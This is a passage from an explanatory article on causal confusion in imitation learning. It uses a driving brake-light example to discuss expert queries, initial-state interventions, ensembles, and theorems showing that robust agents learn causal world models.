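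However, the expert also has to label the other 900 frames from the first drive, on which all the rules agree. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn rewards similar to those of a policy that never saw the previous action. Their own expert-query method earned higher rewards than DAgger with far fewer queries, though on Hopper it closed only part of the gap. DAgger also requires the learner to make mistakes during training, which on a real road would mean driving at pedestrians.

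### Choosing how each demonstration starts

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) intervene only at the start of each demonstration, setting the system to a random state from which the expert takes over. The expert records these demonstrations but answers no further queries, and the method uses no reward.

For each feature of the first observation, the method looks for a state variable that is statistically related both to that feature and to one of the expert's first few actions. If it finds none, it removes the feature from the policy's input.

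At the first observation, the starting state has been drawn at random, so it has no earlier cause. A marker that shows the previous action has no action to show yet, so it is unrelated to the starting state. By the second step, the marker and the expert's next action are correlated because both depend on how the run began.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost surely never removes a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the causal structure does not change over time and that the expert responds within a fixed number of steps, using only features that reflect the underlying state. It also requires a technical continuity condition.

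However, the method can also keep variables that don't influence the expert's actions. For example, a car might have a collision-warning lamp that the driver never looks at. Whether a pedestrian is present at the start affects both the lamp and the braking, so the method would keep the lamp.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and Reacher, where it moves a two-jointed arm to a target. In both, a marker in the corner of the image showed the previous action. The method did much better than ordinary cloning and nearly as well as covering the marker by hand. It still fell short of the covered-marker results on Reacher, probably because the image features were not fully separate.

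Random starts would have another benefit for the driving policy. If some demonstrations began with a pedestrian already ahead and the car not yet braking, their first frames would show the missing combination of a pedestrian with the light off.

### Training several solutions to the same data

De Haan and colleagues' network is an example of a broader strategy of training several different solutions to the same data and asking about the inputs on which they disagree. New random seeds alone may not produce different solutions, but engineers can make them differ by hiding different features from each. They can also train the solutions to disagree on unlabeled inputs while still fitting the labeled ones. The unlabeled inputs must then include combinations of features that are absent from the recordings, because solutions that fit the recordings perfectly agree on every recorded input.

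A yes-or-no question is most useful when it splits the candidates evenly, as a question about each missing combination does with the four braking rules. With the 2^24 rules that fit the earlier ten-input recording, 24 such questions are enough to identify the correct rule.

Without those answers, the set only shows which inputs the data leave undecided. Every member fits equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer one. A vote among the four braking rules is tied on both missing combinations. If the training procedure produced ten copies of the light rule, that rule would win the vote, although the evidence would be the same.

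Being cautious does not solve the problem either. A car that brakes whenever any of the four rules would make it brake follows (P OR L), and under that rule it never moves off again. If the procedure never produces the right rule, all the candidates can give the same wrong answer.

### What an agent must know to adapt

Interventions can also show what a successful policy has learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model.

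In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible policy. A local intervention replaces each value of a variable with a chosen value, for example by making it rain or moving every object 10 cm to the left. The agent knows which intervention has happened but can't retrain.

If the agent is optimal under every random mixture of such interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If its regret is small but not zero, its policies determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links. The errors in this model grow in proportion to the regret.

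The two models of rain and wipers, which fit the same recordings equally well, show how decisions can reveal a causal link. Suppose an agent that can't see the road has to guess whether the wipers are on. It knows that someone has either made it rain, with probability q, or switched the wipers off, with probability 1 − q.

- If rain causes wiping, the wipers are on with probability 0.9q. The best guess changes from "off" to "on" when q passes 0.56.
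- If wiping causes rain, making it rain leaves the wipers on in the usual 26% of cases. The best guess is always "off".

An agent that guesses well for every q must therefore behave differently in the two worlds. The value of q at which it changes its guess also gives the probability of 0.9, since 0.5/0.56 is about 0.9. Richens and Everitt's proof recovers the whole model from switching points like this one.

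The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This holds for prediction but not for driving.
- No single policy may be best in every environment, since an agent could then succeed without knowing anything about the causes.
- The agent must cope with interventions on all the variables that influence the utility, including ones it can't observe.
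- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions have measure zero, but as the cruise control example showed, engineered systems can fall into such exceptions by design.

The theorem implies that if the training data leave the causal model undetermined, no learner can guarantee low regret under all these interventions without further assumptions. A simplicity prior might pick the right model, but the data don't ensure that it will. Like the earlier result about agreeing with the expert on every intervention, the theorem doesn't apply to a policy that is used in only a few new situations.

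### Later versions of the theorem

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their environment, a setting closer to driving. A shorter version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an algorithm for inferring the causal model from an agent's decisions. The algorithm requires optimal decisions and some prior knowledge, including which variables the utility depends on directly.

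Adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals in one fully observed environment. Suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition from one state to the next with an error of at most

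√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have learned any transition probabilities.

But a model of transitions doesn't reveal causal relations between variables that change at the same time. If the pedal and the brake light always change in the same frame, an agent can predict both correctly even if its model has the causal arrow running from the light to the pedal. The error would matter only if someone rewired the light. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result, with the same limitation, for agents that do well only on average and may act randomly.

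These results assume that the agent knows which environment it is in, or that there is only one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Suppose an icy road and a dry one look the same at some point but call for different actions. An agent that does well on both must reach that point with different memories, so it must have learned something about the road earlier, for instance by testing the brakes. If the agent always reaches that point, loses 10 units of reward by taking the wrong action there, and has a regret of 1 unit on each road, then the total variation distance between the two distributions of memories is at least 0.8, ignoring discounting.

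### Learning from records of experiments

A learner that can't intervene during training can still study others' experiments. The agents Lampinen and colleagues trained on an expert's experiments, described earlier, could use a causal link absent from their training data.

This works because the expert's strategy has two parts. The first is a fixed sequence of interventions, which cloning can easily copy. The agent learns what it needs to know about a new system's causal structure by carrying out these interventions. The second turns the results into an action, and the training records contain many examples of this step.

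The agents' choices matched the optimal strategy more closely than they matched rules based on correlations or the rule of repeating whichever action had worked best during the experiments. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agents learned to experiment on only those five, even when the set was new.

Another experiment used written explanations, with no new actions, to separate rules that fit the training data equally well. In that data, the correct object differed from the others in color, shape and texture at once, so a rule based on any one of these features fit. The agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of the features. In tests where each feature pointed to a different object, they generally chose according to the feature in the explanations.

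Lampinen and colleagues found a similar benefit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four example experiments in which the relevant feature was one of two, then tested it on experiments in which a third feature was relevant. It succeeded only when the prompt included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

All of these tests use small systems with few possible experiments, and they depend on training data that contain interventions. The recordings in the brake light example contain no experiments, such as a driver tapping the brakes to check for ice.

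### When interventions don't settle the question

Some variables are impossible or dangerous to set. De Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner might encounter. A simulator avoids the danger, but engineers can vary only what it models. Even in a simulator, changing one feature of an image may also change others.

An expert may also give wrong answers about unusual states. Random errors slow the process. If the expert is wrong 20% of the time and the rules allow for this, each answer shifts the odds by only 1.2 bits on average, so overcoming a 200-bit gap takes about 167 answers instead of the 31 calculated earlier.

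Systematic errors are worse. A driver who sees a still image with the brake light on might assume the car is already stopping for a good reason and answer "brake". More answers of this kind would strengthen the light rule. The experts in de Haan and colleagues' Atari tests were trained networks, which may respond arbitrarily in states they never visited in training. That could be another reason the queries failed there, but the researchers did not test it.

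Finally, the cause may be missing from the observations. Pfrommer and colleagues give the example of a driver who reacts to a honk that the car's sensors don't detect. The driver would give different answers about the same image with and without the honk, and no choice of visible features could explain the difference. The researchers could conclude that something was missing, but the policy could not respond to the honk without a microphone.
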